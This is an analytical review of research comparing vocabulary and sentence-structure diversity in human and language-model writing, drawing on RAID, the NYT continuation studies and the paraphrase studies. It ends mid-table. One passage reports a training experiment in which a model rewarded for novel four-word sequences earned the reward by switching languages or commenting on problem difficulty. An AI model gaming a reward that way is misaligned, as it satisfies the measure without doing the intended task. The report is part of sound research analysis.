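Dugan and colleagues built the RAID collection in 2024 to test programs that detect model-written text. Zanotto and Aroyehun analyzed 467,985 texts from RAID in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025). The collection starts from 13,371 human documents in eight genres: scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), wrote counterparts to each document. A typical prompt is a request for the abstract of a paper with a given title.

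Each model ran under two or four decoding settings, for a total of 34 model-written versions of every document. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Some models also ran with a repetition penalty.

| Writer and setting | Words per text | TTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 301 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, greedy | 267 | 0.60 |
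| GPT-4, sampling | 290 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 Chat, sampling | 281 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 Chat, sampling with penalty | 265 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2, greedy | 365 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, sampling | 315 | 0.58 |
| MPT, greedy | 362 | 0.20 |
| MPT, greedy with penalty | 192 | 1.00 |
| MPT, sampling with penalty | 246 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 with greedy decoding scored slightly below people, and with sampling it scored slightly above them. The other models ranged from 0.10 to 1.00, and much of this variation came from the repetition penalty. All 12 settings with a penalty scored above people, but only four of the 22 without one did. The average over all 34 settings is 0.65, almost the same as the human average, but only because of how many settings of each kind RAID includes. The settings with a penalty average 0.81 and the others 0.56, so with a different mix the model average could have been well above or below the human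 one.

Both extremes indicate poor writing. At a TTR of 0.10, a 365-word text contains only about 36 different words, so GPT-2 must have been repeating itself in loops. At 1.00, practically no word appears twice in about 200 words. Such a text can use "the," "of" and "and" only once each, whereas the boat passage used "the" six times in 25 words. MPT's sentences under these settings averaged 47 to 49 words, about twice the human average of 23.5, probably because the penalty discouraged periods as well as words.

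Text length makes even the close comparison with GPT-4 uncertain. Zanotto and Aroyehun's standard errors imply that the lengths of the human texts had a standard deviation of about 320 words, compared with about 94 for GPT-4 with sampling. Greater variation in length can raise the average TTR, because TTR falls steeply at first and then more slowly as a text gets longer. Suppose a writer's 300-word texts have a TTR of 0.50. Under Heaps' law, with β at 0.595, the same writer would score about 0.78 in a 100-word text and 0.41 in a 500-word text. Those two texts also average 300 words, but their average TTR is 0.59. The mix of very short and very long human texts may therefore have inflated their average TTR of 0.64.

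GPT-3 scored 0.63 to 0.66, about the same as people, but the score is misleading because its texts averaged fewer than 140 words. At that length, a writer with the same habits as the people in RAID should have scored much higher.

Zanotto and Aroyehun also trained a classifier to tell human from model-written text, and a lower TTR made it more likely to label a text as human. They nevertheless conclude that the human texts had more varied vocabulary, which the TTR figures don't support for the collection as a whole.

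### Spread in RAID

In the same study, Zanotto and Aroyehun report that model-written texts generally vary less than human ones, and that newer models have become similar to one another in how much their texts vary. To measure variation, they described each text by ten features, including its length, sentence length, TTR and dependency length. They then averaged these features across each group of texts, measured how far each text lay from its group's average, and took the standard deviation of those distances.

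This measure of spread is odd because a group would score zero if every text in it lay equally far from the average, however different the texts were from one another. The result is also weak evidence about vocabulary, since TTR is only one of the ten features. In the comparison of genres, the human scores reach several hundred. TTR can't exceed 1, so differences in text length must account for most of those scores.

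A second test, using embeddings that represent style, gave a different result. The chat models varied about as much as people did, and more than the same models without chat training. The MATTR scores for the essays in Kendro and colleagues' study are better evidence of a narrow spread in vocabulary, because they measure only vocabulary and every writer answered the same question.

### More variety in each document, but fewer rare words

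Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, studied search engines that rank documents by the words they share with a query. They needed human and model-written documents with the same meaning, so they had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, paraphrase eight collections. These included forum answers, web pages, Wikipedia passages and scientific papers. They also used HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers behind *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*

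They report that the model-written documents had a higher average TTR in every collection. Length could explain part of this in some collections. The paraphrases of FEVER, a set of Wikipedia passages, averaged 90 words and the originals 113, a difference that could raise TTR by about 10 percent on its own. But in ANTIQUE, a set of forum answers, and HotpotQA, another Wikipedia set, the paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals, which should have lowered their TTR.

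Huang and colleagues then combined the documents in each collection and counted how often each word appeared. Zipf's law is the observation that if words are ranked from most to least common, frequency falls with rank roughly as

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α.

When α is 1, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A higher α means that the most common words make up a larger share of the text. The researchers estimated one α for the 2,000 most common words and another for the rest.

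Among the common words, α was lower for the models in every collection except the scientific papers, so in those eight collections the models used the common words more evenly than people did. Among the rarer words, α was higher for the models in all nine collections. In ANTIQUE it was 1.65 for people and 1.85 for Llama 3, which means the word ranked 20,000th is about 44 times rarer than the word ranked 2,000th in the human answers and about 71 times rarer in Llama 3's paraphrases.

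The paraphrases make this a fairly strong test because both versions of a document cover the same subject, and Llama 3 was given the original text, including its rare words. It tended to drop specialized words such as "catalyzes" and "noncoding," and emotional ones such as "humiliated." It used "significant" more often where people had written "important," and added more words like "furthermore." It also used more synonyms for the same concept than people did. A model that switches between common synonyms will repeat words less often within a document, even if it uses the same synonyms in every document.

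The pattern held at three temperatures, and with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on the three collections where the researchers tried them. But these were all small models, and the ChatGPT answers in HC3 came from an early version. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models choose more varied common words and that models learn rare words poorly, but they didn't test either explanation. Comparing these models with base models would have been a good start, but every model in the study had been trained to follow instructions or to chat.

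Among newer models, too, those that use words more evenly can use fewer rare words. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model answers to short market-research tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 used their words more evenly than Gemini 2.5 but produced fewer words that appeared only once. In the sentence-completion tasks, people used words more evenly than any of the models, so the tendency of models to use common words more evenly than people may not extend to very short answers.

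### Eight million words by models and by people

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, made a much larger pooled comparison, using 8 million words written by various models and 8 million written by people, all from a public dataset, the *Human vs LLM Text Corpus*. The model-written half contained 46,260 types and the human half 122,758, more than two and a half times as many.

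Massaro also counted sequences of two, three and four words. In the table below, "repeats" is the share of occurrences whose sequence had appeared earlier in the same half, calculated from Massaro's totals.

| Sequence | Different sequences, models | Different sequences, people | Repeats, models | Repeats, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word | 46,260 | 122,758 | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Two words | 1,249,862 | 1,923,405 | 83.5% | 74.5% |
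| Three words | 3,389,498 | 4,645,899 | 52.7% | 34.4% |
| Four words | 4,647,626 | 5,892,513 | 31.2% | 11.3% |

In a collection this large, almost every individual word is a repeat in both the model-written and the human-written half. The halves differ much more in how often they repeat longer sequences. Nearly a third of the four-word sequences in the model-written half were repeats, compared with about a ninth in the human half. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model-written half and 870 times in the human half.

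The gap in the number of different sequences narrows instead as the sequences get longer. People used 165 percent more different words than the models but only 27 percent more different four-word sequences. Most four-word sequences occur just once even in the model-written half, which limits how far apart the two totals can be. The share of repeats is therefore more useful for comparing phrases.

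### How pooling can reverse the result

A made-up example shows how model-written texts can be more varied than human texts individually but less varied as a group. Suppose ten people and ten models each write 100 words. Each human text has 60 types, 30 of which appear in all ten. Each model-written text has 65 types, 50 of which appear in all ten. Every other type appears in only one text.

| | People | Models |
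| --- | --- | --- |
| Types per text | 60 | 65 |
| Types shared by all ten texts | 30 | 50 |
| Types found only in that text | 30 | 15 |
| TTR per text | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Types in all ten texts together | 30 + 10 × 30 = 330 | 50 + 10 × 15 = 200 |
| Pooled TTR | 330/1,000 = 0.33 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |

In general, if each text has V types and S of them appear in every text, k texts together have

S + k × (V − S)

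types. The shared words count once, however many texts there are, while each new text adds its own V − S words. The model leads with one text, 65 types to 60. Adding a second text is enough to put people ahead, 90 to 80, and with 100 texts the totals are 3,030 and 1,550. Real collections grow more slowly because a word that is new to one text often turns up in a later one.

Of the studies here, the one by Huang and colleagues comes closest to finding this pattern in real texts. Their model-written documents had a higher TTR individually, but rare words thinned out faster in the combined collections. Massaro's figures fit the same explanation but can't confirm it. They don't include an average TTR for single texts, so the models in that dataset may also have been less varied within texts.

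A difference in text length can produce the same kind of reversal. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares Gemini and GPT-4o Mini in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Gemini had the higher TTR (0.81 to 0.96, against 0.46 to 0.71), but GPT-4o Mini produced about three and a half times as many different words in total. The reversal arose because Gemini's answers were much shorter. Researchers therefore have to rule out length before they attribute a reversal to shared vocabulary.

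### Measuring the overlap directly

Researchers can also measure how much vocabulary two texts share. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models from 2024 and 2025 write roughly 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. They had 19 models write the prompts, whereas other studies often use one prompt wording throughout, which can make the outputs look alike.

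They compared each pair of poems using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of content words that appear in both poems divided by the number that appear in either. In the made-up example, which counts all words, the similarity is 30/90 = 0.33 for two human texts and 50/80 = 0.63 for two model-written ones. Poems by the same model, in the same form and on the same topic, had average similarities between 0.08 for couplets and 0.16 for haiku. These values are lower partly because they exclude words such as "the".

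These models had large vocabularies but relied heavily on a small part of them. Every model used "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66 percent. Ministral models opened 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush." A count of distinct words doesn't show this reliance, because a word used once in 70,000 poems adds as much to the total as a word used in half of them.

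Matthews and Hamilton measured this concentration as the share of content-word occurrences made up by the most common 1 percent of content words, counting each word once per poem. The share was 46 to 62 percent in the models' poems and 25 percent in 1,442 published human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more distinct content words, so its top 1 percent includes more words. If the human poems had 10,000 distinct content words and a model's had 50,000, the comparison would be between the top 100 words and the top 500. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would remove this problem. As Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge, the human poems also weren't balanced by form or topic, and published poets are at the high end of human ability.

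### Misspellings and names

A pooled count treats every new string of letters as a new word, including misspellings. Massaro's human half had 76,498 more types than the model-written half. If 1% of the words in the human half were misspelled and none of the misspellings repeated, they would add 80,000 types and explain the whole gap. Real misspellings often repeat, so their contribution must be smaller, but informal human writing could plausibly contain enough of them to matter.

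Model-written texts also contain errors of this kind. Matthews and Hamilton found that GPT-OSS had split some words with hyphens, such as "fle-eting" and "ech-oes," which made "eting" and "oes" look like words that only GPT-OSS used.

Misspellings can't explain the gap in repeated four-word phrases, though. A misspelled word belongs to at most four such phrases, so even with one error in every hundred words, fewer than 5 percent of the four-word phrases in the human half would contain one. The gap is about 20 percentage points. The evidence that models repeat phrases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use a smaller vocabulary.

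Massaro fitted a Zipf slope to the model-written half and the human-written half, where a steeper slope means heavier reliance on the most common words or sequences. To check the influence of one-off words, Massaro repeated part of the analysis without anything that appeared only once. With words reduced to their dictionary forms, the single-word slopes were 2.05 for models and 1.55 for people. Without the one-off words, they were 1.91 and 1.65, so the gap shrank by about half. For four-word sequences, it shrank by a little over a third. Models still had the steeper slope each time. Removing one-off words also removes genuine rare words, so the true vocabulary gap could lie between the two results or above them.

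Names are harder to deal with because whether to exclude them depends on the question. They reveal little about a writer's command of English, but a text that names particular people and places is more specific than one that doesn't. Three of the articles that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed found fewer proper nouns in model-written text. A report that names six local officials can contain up to a dozen word types and dozens of phrases that a vaguer report wouldn't. Names are also more common than misspellings in most writing, so they could account for a larger share of the phrase gap. Reporting the count with and without names would show how much of the gap they explain.

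### Topics and authors

The range of topics matters even more than misspellings, since a hundred texts on different subjects will contain more distinct words than a hundred on the same subject. Massaro matched the number of words in the two halves but not the topics. The model-written half came from "a number of prompts" given to "a variety of models," and the human half was a random selection from the dataset's human texts. If several models answered the same prompt, their answers would share words and phrases for that reason alone. Innovatiana's *Human vs LLM Text Corpus*, a catalogue entry for the dataset, says that some texts aren't labelled with the model that wrote them, so sorting the texts by model would be difficult.

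Massaro's own totals suggest that the two halves contain different kinds of writing. The totals are consistent with counting sequences only within sentences. If so, subtracting the number of two-word sequences from the number of words gives the number of sentences, and subtracting the number of three-word sequences from the number of two-word sequences gives the number of sentences with at least two words. The difference between these two results is the number of one-word sentences, which is about 19,300 in the human half and only 216 in the model-written half. These could be exclamations, headings or leftover pieces of web pages. Some of the difference between the halves may be real variety in how people write, but some could come from poorly cleaned data.

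The number of authors is another problem, as it was in Su and colleagues' essay pools. The human half of a collection may come from thousands of people, and the other half from far fewer models. This difference can change which half shows more variety. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), people used about twice as many different words as any one model, but all the models together used more than people did.

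Massaro also compared two books, which avoids the problem of many authors. One was *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 "memoir" that Forrest Xiao assembled from ChatGPT's answers. The other was an excerpt of about the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian's autobiography. In about 31,000 words, ChatGPT used 2,316 types and Adams 4,666. About 24 percent of ChatGPT's four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 1 percent of Adams's. ChatGPT used the phrase "as an AI" 110 times. However, one early chatbot and one accomplished stylist can't represent models and people in general. An ordinary person's memoir, written in short answers to a series of prompts, would be a fairer comparison.

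Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built a collection better suited to this purpose. They started from 500 samples of British English, collected in 2021 from many genres, and had models ranging from a GPT-3 model to GPT-4.5 continue the first 500 words of each. The remaining 1,500 or so words of each human sample serve as the comparison, so each model text is matched to a human text in topic and genre. The collection includes model texts generated at temperatures of 0 and 1.

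Researchers could make a fair pooled count from this collection by taking the same number of words from every continuation and its human counterpart, then counting types for each model separately and for several models together, with and without names. The human samples would still come from many people, while each set of continuations would come from a single model. The opening 500 words also provide the model with names, specialized terms and a style to follow, which could make its vocabulary more varied than a one-line prompt would.

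### From fewer phrases to fewer ideas

Massaro also concludes from the phrase counts that a person is likely to express more ideas than a model in a fixed number of words. Massaro imagines two simple text generators, one built from each half of the dataset. Each generator takes the last three words and picks a fourth that followed them somewhere in its half. The human half offers more choices, so its generator can produce more different sentences. Massaro then assumes that two word sequences make the same claim if and only if they are identical. Under this assumption, which Massaro calls coarse, more different sentences mean more ideas.

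Tevet and Berant (2020) tested the second part of the assumption in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked people to write sets of replies to the same prompt. Some sets had to contain different ideas and others similar ideas, but the writers were encouraged to vary their wording in both. For example, one prompt asked what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, and a set with similar ideas included "Not much," "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful."

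Counting different phrases mostly failed to separate the two kinds of set. Human raters did much better, and automatic measures of meaning fell in between. The test was deliberately hard because the writers were trying to disguise similar ideas by wording them differently. Varied phrases and varied ideas may go together more often in ordinary writing, but the test shows that a text collection with many different phrases doesn't necessarily contain many different ideas.

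Repeated phrases don't imply repeated ideas. "One of the most" can introduce a claim about a disease, a film or a football team, so its 2,787 appearances could be in 2,787 different claims. Four words are usually too few to show that two texts share an idea. Longer repeated passages would be better evidence, because two texts that share a whole paragraph have at least some ideas in common.

A training experiment illustrates the risk of treating varied wording as equivalent to varied meaning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded a model for using four-word sequences that didn't appear in its other answers to the same prompt. The model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its answers were less varied in meaning than those of a model rewarded directly for differences in meaning.

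Massaro's conclusion may still be right, since Guo and colleagues measured meaning more directly and also found more variety in people's writing than in the models'. But in the college applicants' statements, the words became more varied while the ideas became less varied, so counting words can give the wrong answer about ideas.

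## Sentence structure when models continue or rewrite human text

In mixed collections, models and people often write about different subjects, which can make one side's sentences look more varied. Continuation studies reduce this problem by giving a model the headline or opening of a human-written text, letting it write the rest, and comparing its version with the person's. Each model-written text then has a human counterpart on the same subject and in the same genre. Matching the genre matters because sentence structure differs a great deal between genres such as recipes and obituaries.

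### What a shared opening controls for

Studies differ in how much human text they give the model. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues supplied a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article's opening paragraph. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) supplied the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article or the first 180 words of a news article. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) supplied about 500 words. A longer opening shows the model the writer's style as well as the subject.

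Even with a shared opening, the model has less information than the journalist, who writes the first paragraph from a full set of facts rather than just a headline. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a person given only the headline would also have to repeat it or invent plausible details, but they didn't collect such paragraphs because of the cost. Some differences in grammar may therefore come from differences in information. For example, a journalist who knows an official's name and the date of a vote will write phrases that a model can produce only by guessing.

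The design also compares many human authors with one model, as the pools of essays did. Newspaper editors and Wikipedia's style rules make the human authors' writing more alike than forum users' writing would be, but differences between authors remain.

Two people continuing the same opening would also write different sentences, so some gap between model and human text is normal. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore measures each gap relative to the difference between two consecutive chunks of the same human text. A gap counts for less on features that vary a lot within people's own writing.

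### Base models and the *New York Times* in 2023

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues collected more than 13,000 articles that the *Times* published between October 2023 and January 2024. All six of their base models were released earlier, so the articles could not have been in the training data. The table groups sentences by length, using the study's counts.

| Words in the sentence | People | LLaMA 65B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
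| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 19% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| 11–20 | 25% | 34% | 35% | 34% |
| 21–30 | 25% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 31–40 | 19% | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| 41 or more | 12% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

Half of the journalists' sentences had 11 to 30 words, compared with nearly two-thirds of the models'. Most of the difference is in longer sentences. The share of sentences over 40 words was more than twice as high for the journalists as for the models.

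The journalists' job may explain more of the difference in sentence length than the 200-token limit on the models' output. They had to summarize a whole article in an opening paragraph, which averaged fewer than two sentences, so they had good reason to write long ones. The token limit probably isn't the main reason, because LLaMA 65B wrote about three sentences per article, or roughly 50 words, far below the limit.

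The journalists' sentences were more complex by some measures and the models' by others. Among sentences of 21 to 30 words, the average dependency length was 3.64 words for the journalists and 3.51 to 3.53 for the LLaMA and Mistral models. The journalists also scored higher on Ω, which measures how efficiently words are ordered, so their longer dependencies came from the sentence structures they chose. The models used more subordinate clauses, even though their sentences were shorter on average.

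The journalists also used a more varied vocabulary than the models, but the size of the difference depends on the model and the measure. The average TTR over 1,000-token segments was 0.49 for the journalists and 0.42 to 0.47 for the models. The journalists scored 96.5 on MTLD, far above Falcon's 57.4 but only 2 percent above LLaMA 65B's 94.6.

### Words and grammatical word types

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues analyzed the same paragraphs in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. They used the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists built by hand. It contains 298 syntactic constructions, which are ways of combining words and phrases, and a dictionary of about 44,000 entries sorted into about 1,400 lexical types.

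A lexical entry is a word in one grammatical use. "Law" in "the law changed" and "law" in "there is a law that boats need lights" are separate entries, because only the second takes a clause. A lexical type is a category of entries that behave the same way grammatically. A writer can therefore use many different words that belong to only a few types, or a small vocabulary spread over many types.

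The study's finding that people used about twice as many different words as any one model is based on counts of vocabulary entries that only one side used. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used 5,302 entries that LLaMA 65B didn't, and LLaMA used 2,745 that the journalists didn't. The total vocabularies would have the same ratio only if they had no entries in common. If they shared 10,000 entries, for example, the totals would be 15,302 and 12,745, making the journalists' vocabulary 20 percent larger.

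The researchers then drew a sample of the same size from the six models' combined texts. The models used 2,398 entries that the journalists did not, and the journalists used 1,721 that the models did not, so the models used 677 more entries overall. Zamaraeva and colleagues do not explain this reversal. One possible explanation is that each model invents different details for the same headline.

They measured variety in constructions and lexical types with the Shannon index. The last column of this table gives the number of equally common categories that would produce each score H, which is e^H.

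| | Shannon index (H) | Equally common categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructions, people | 3.342 | 28.3 |
| Constructions, models | 3.221–3.284 | 25.1–26.7 |
| Lexical types, people | 4.727 | 113 |
| Lexical types, models | 4.700–4.877 | 110–131 |

People used constructions only 6 to 13 percent more evenly than the models did. The models' pooled text scored 3.265, lower than LLaMA 65B alone. Pooling added a few rare constructions but also reinforced the common ones that all the models used often.

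Five of the six models used a more varied range of lexical types than people did, but that isn't necessarily a strength. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same texts, found that pronouns such as "I," "we" and "you" were among the types that most set these base models apart from newer ones. News reports use such words mainly in quotations, so the base models may have gained variety partly by drifting away from news style.

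Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 journalists who had each written more than 100 of the sentences. The journalists differed more from one another in grammar than they did from the models, and the models barely differed among themselves. The researchers suggest that a model writes like an average author. But each model wrote about all of the newspaper's subjects, while a journalist usually covers only a few. Any broad mixture of texts, even one written by people, would tend to be closer to each journalist than the journalists are to one another. A better test would compare each journalist only with continuations of that journalist's own articles.

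### Longer sentences from newer models

Gude and colleagues repeated the comparison with *Times* articles from February to May 2025 and six instruction-tuned models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They call these the 2025 models, although the models' training data ends in 2024.

| Writers | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
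| *Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| *Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Instruction-tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

Sentence length in the newspaper hardly changed, but the models went from writing shorter sentences than the journalists to writing longer ones. Short sentences made up about a third of the journalists' text but almost disappeared from the models' text.

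Longer sentences did not come with more variety. The journalists again scored highest on the Shannon index for variety of constructions, and the 2025 models scored below the 2023 models. The 2023 models had the most varied lexical types, and the 2025 models had the least varied. The newer models also used a narrower range of punctuation. GPT-4o produced few semicolons, dashes or quotations, all of which are common in newspapers.

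The human lead in constructions may be slightly larger than the scores show. The grammar failed to parse about 5 percent of the 2025 *Times* sentences, compared with about 2 percent of the models', and unparsed sentences add nothing to the counts.

The constructions that most distinguished the 2025 models from the *Times* included adjectives before nouns and sentence-ending clauses such as "killing all on board". The journalists used more proper names, measurements and fragments. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models avoid specifics because developers trained them to avoid false statements. Working from only a headline could have had a similar effect, since a model must either invent the names and dates it doesn't know or leave them out. But the 2023 models received just as little information and apparently invented more.

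The researchers also found the newer models' text easier for the grammar program to parse. The program needed 4.6 seconds for the average GPT-4o sentence and 12.2 for the average 2025 *Times* sentence, even though GPT-4o's sentences were longer. A few very long sentences can dominate such averages, so comparing sentences of the same length is safer. At 41 to 45 tokens, the program took 36 seconds for GPT-4o, 38 for Llama 3.3 and 52 for the *Times*. It took 49 or 50 for Mistral and the two smaller Qwen models, almost as long as for the journalists. So only some of the newer models wrote sentences that were clearly easier to parse at the same length. The program's parsing times don't establish how easily people read the sentences.

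### Three changes at once

Gude and colleagues link the loss of variety to instruction tuning, but their comparison can't isolate its effect because the 2025 models were also newer and received a different prompt. The base models continued from the headline and three words. The newer models were instructed to act as a professional journalist and write "one paragraph of several sentences," for example two or three. That request alone could discourage fragments and very short sentences.

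The most closely matched models in the data are two versions of Mistral 7B, which are the same size and from the same company. The share of short sentences fell from 38 percent for the 2023 base version to 4 percent for the later instruction-tuned version, and the average sentence length rose from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens. Model size can't explain these differences, but the model's version, its tuning and the prompt could.

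Reinhart and colleagues made a tighter comparison using six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. All six received the same 500-word openings from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. The tuned models, but not the base models, were also instructed to write the next 500 words in the same style, tone and diction.

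The researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how English varies between situations. Two of them stand out:

- A present participial clause is built on an "-ing" verb, as in "The boat crossed the river, carrying two passengers." The tuned models used these clauses at two to five times the human rate.
- A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "destruction" from "destroy." The tuned models used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate.

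The Llama base models were much closer to human rates on both. Tuning seems to have moved Llama 3 away from human grammar, even though the tuned versions were told to match the writer's style. The base models didn't receive that instruction, so it could have caused the difference. But a request to copy someone's style seems unlikely to triple the rate of a construction that the person rarely used.

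Larger models didn't write more like people than smaller ones did. A classifier that used only the 66 features correctly identified the source of 66 percent of texts from six models and human writers, compared with 14 percent by chance. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2 percent of model-written texts for human ones.

Text with human-like averages can still differ from human writing. One continuation by the smaller Llama base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. The counts per 1,000 words also don't measure how much a writer varies from sentence to sentence, though a writer who uses one construction several times as often as other people has less room for other constructions.

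Tuned models overused participial clauses in these studies but base models did not, which helps to explain why the findings seem to conflict. Gude and colleagues found that participial clauses were among the constructions that tuned models used more often than human writers did. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who tested only base models, counted 1,736 participial clauses in 25,000 human sentences from the *Times* and an average of 1,116 in the models' text.

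### Wikipedia, news and simple explanations

Ju and colleagues studied how widely sentences vary, using far more text. Llama 2 70B's versions of Wikipedia text alone contain over 200 million sentences. They also had models rewrite news articles and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For ELI5, the models received only the question. The models were all instruction-tuned and included Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and two models from Mistral.

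They computed four scores for every sentence:

- the number of different grammatical relations, such as subject and object
- the number of different phrase types, such as noun phrase and prepositional phrase
- the depth of the tree that divides the sentence into phrases
- the Yngve score, which is the average number of left branches on the path from the top of that tree to each word

The Yngve score is high when much of a sentence comes before its main verb. "That the boat the old man built had sunk surprised everyone" would score higher than "Everyone was surprised that the boat the old man built had sunk."

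On nearly every score, the models' sentences varied less than people's. The only clear exception was tree depth on ELI5, where the spread was about the same. Where human text had a long tail of unusually complex sentences, the tail was usually smaller in the models' text, although tree depth was again mostly an exception. Flesch-Kincaid grades also varied less in the models' text.

Whether these models wrote more complex sentences than people, on average, depends on the measure. Llama 2's Wikipedia sentences were shorter than the originals (23.2 words against 24.9) but had deeper syntax trees and higher Yngve scores. In news, Llama 3.3's sentences were longer than people's (27.7 words against 24.6) and had deeper trees, but their Yngve scores were slightly lower. The models' lower spread is much more consistent across measures.

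Ju and colleagues suggest that models exaggerate each kind of writing, making Wikipedia and news more complex and simple explanations simpler. The sentence structures don't support the claim about simple explanations very well. On ELI5, only the Yngve score moved toward simplicity. The numbers of relations and phrase types rose, and Llama 3.3's sentences were longer than people's, at 20.4 words against 18.6. The models were also asked for an "Explain Like I'm Five style reply," so any simplification could come from following instructions.

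Messy human data may explain part of the missing long tail. Web pages contain lists and tables that a parser can mistake for very long sentences. The researchers removed sentences without verbs and those of more than 500 words, but a 300-word list with one verb would have stayed in. They got similar results for the numbers of relations and phrase types with and without this cleaning, but errors that survived the cleaning could have affected both sets of results. Bad data is a less likely explanation for the *Times* results, where sentences of 31 to 40 words, an ordinary length for a newspaper, made up a larger share of the journalists' sentences than of the models'.

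The prompts also set a minimum of 700 words for Wikipedia articles and 500 for news. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words and the originals 442, so the models often had to keep writing after using up the information in the opening. Ju and colleagues noticed that many of the models' articles ended with a summary or praise for the subject, which Wikipedia's editors would normally remove. Stock endings like these could reduce the spread by themselves.

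### Rewriting a finished text

When a model rewrites a complete text, unlike when it continues one, it has all the information the writer included. Any new grammatical patterns must therefore come from the model or the request.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote themselves with essays they wrote with a model. The essays written with a model had 50 percent fewer pronouns, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Models also edited essays from an existing collection. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When people revised the essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

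The base models in the first *Times* study differed from people in the opposite direction. They used more pronouns than the journalists did (6.1 to 7.3 percent of words, compared with 5.3 percent) and fewer adjectives. Genre may account for some of the contrast, since newspaper reports contain few pronouns. The result also fits the finding by Reinhart and colleagues that tuned models favor a noun-heavy style that base models don't share.

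Changes in scientific writing look smaller. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more adverbial clauses in model-revised text, but the language features it measured together explained only 5.6 percent of the variation between original and revised texts.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested whether rewriting makes different writers' texts more alike, using 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished each text, and the researchers compared how much linguistic complexity varied between texts before and after. Both sets of texts came from the same people's drafts, so the study avoids comparing many people with one model. Meaning changed little, with 87 percent of similarity scores above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

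The project appears to have grown into an analysis of more than 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The analysis mainly found that models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is better evidence of lost variety than a gap between one model and hundreds of journalists, because each rewrite is compared with the writer's own draft.

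### Repeated part-of-speech templates

Sentences can share a structure without sharing any words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for such repetition by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes

article – adjective – noun – preposition – article – adjective – noun.

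"A humorous insight into the perceived class" becomes the same sequence, although the two phrases share only the word "a". A sequence that recurs often across a collection is called a syntactic template. The researchers looked for templates of four to eight words and kept the 100 most frequent in each collection.

Nine tuned models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, summarized movie reviews, news articles and medical studies. About 95 percent of the models' movie-review summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38 percent of the human texts. But the human figure averages human-written summaries, at 46 percent, with the reviews the models summarized, at 29 percent. Comparing the models' summaries only with the human summaries is fairer and narrows the gap from 57 points to about 49.

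Adjusting for length reduces it much further for some models. A longer summary has more chances to contain a template, so the researchers also divided the number of templates by the number of words. The table shows their results converted to templates per 1,000 words.

| Writer | Movie summaries | News summaries | Medical summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 40 | 13 | 49 |
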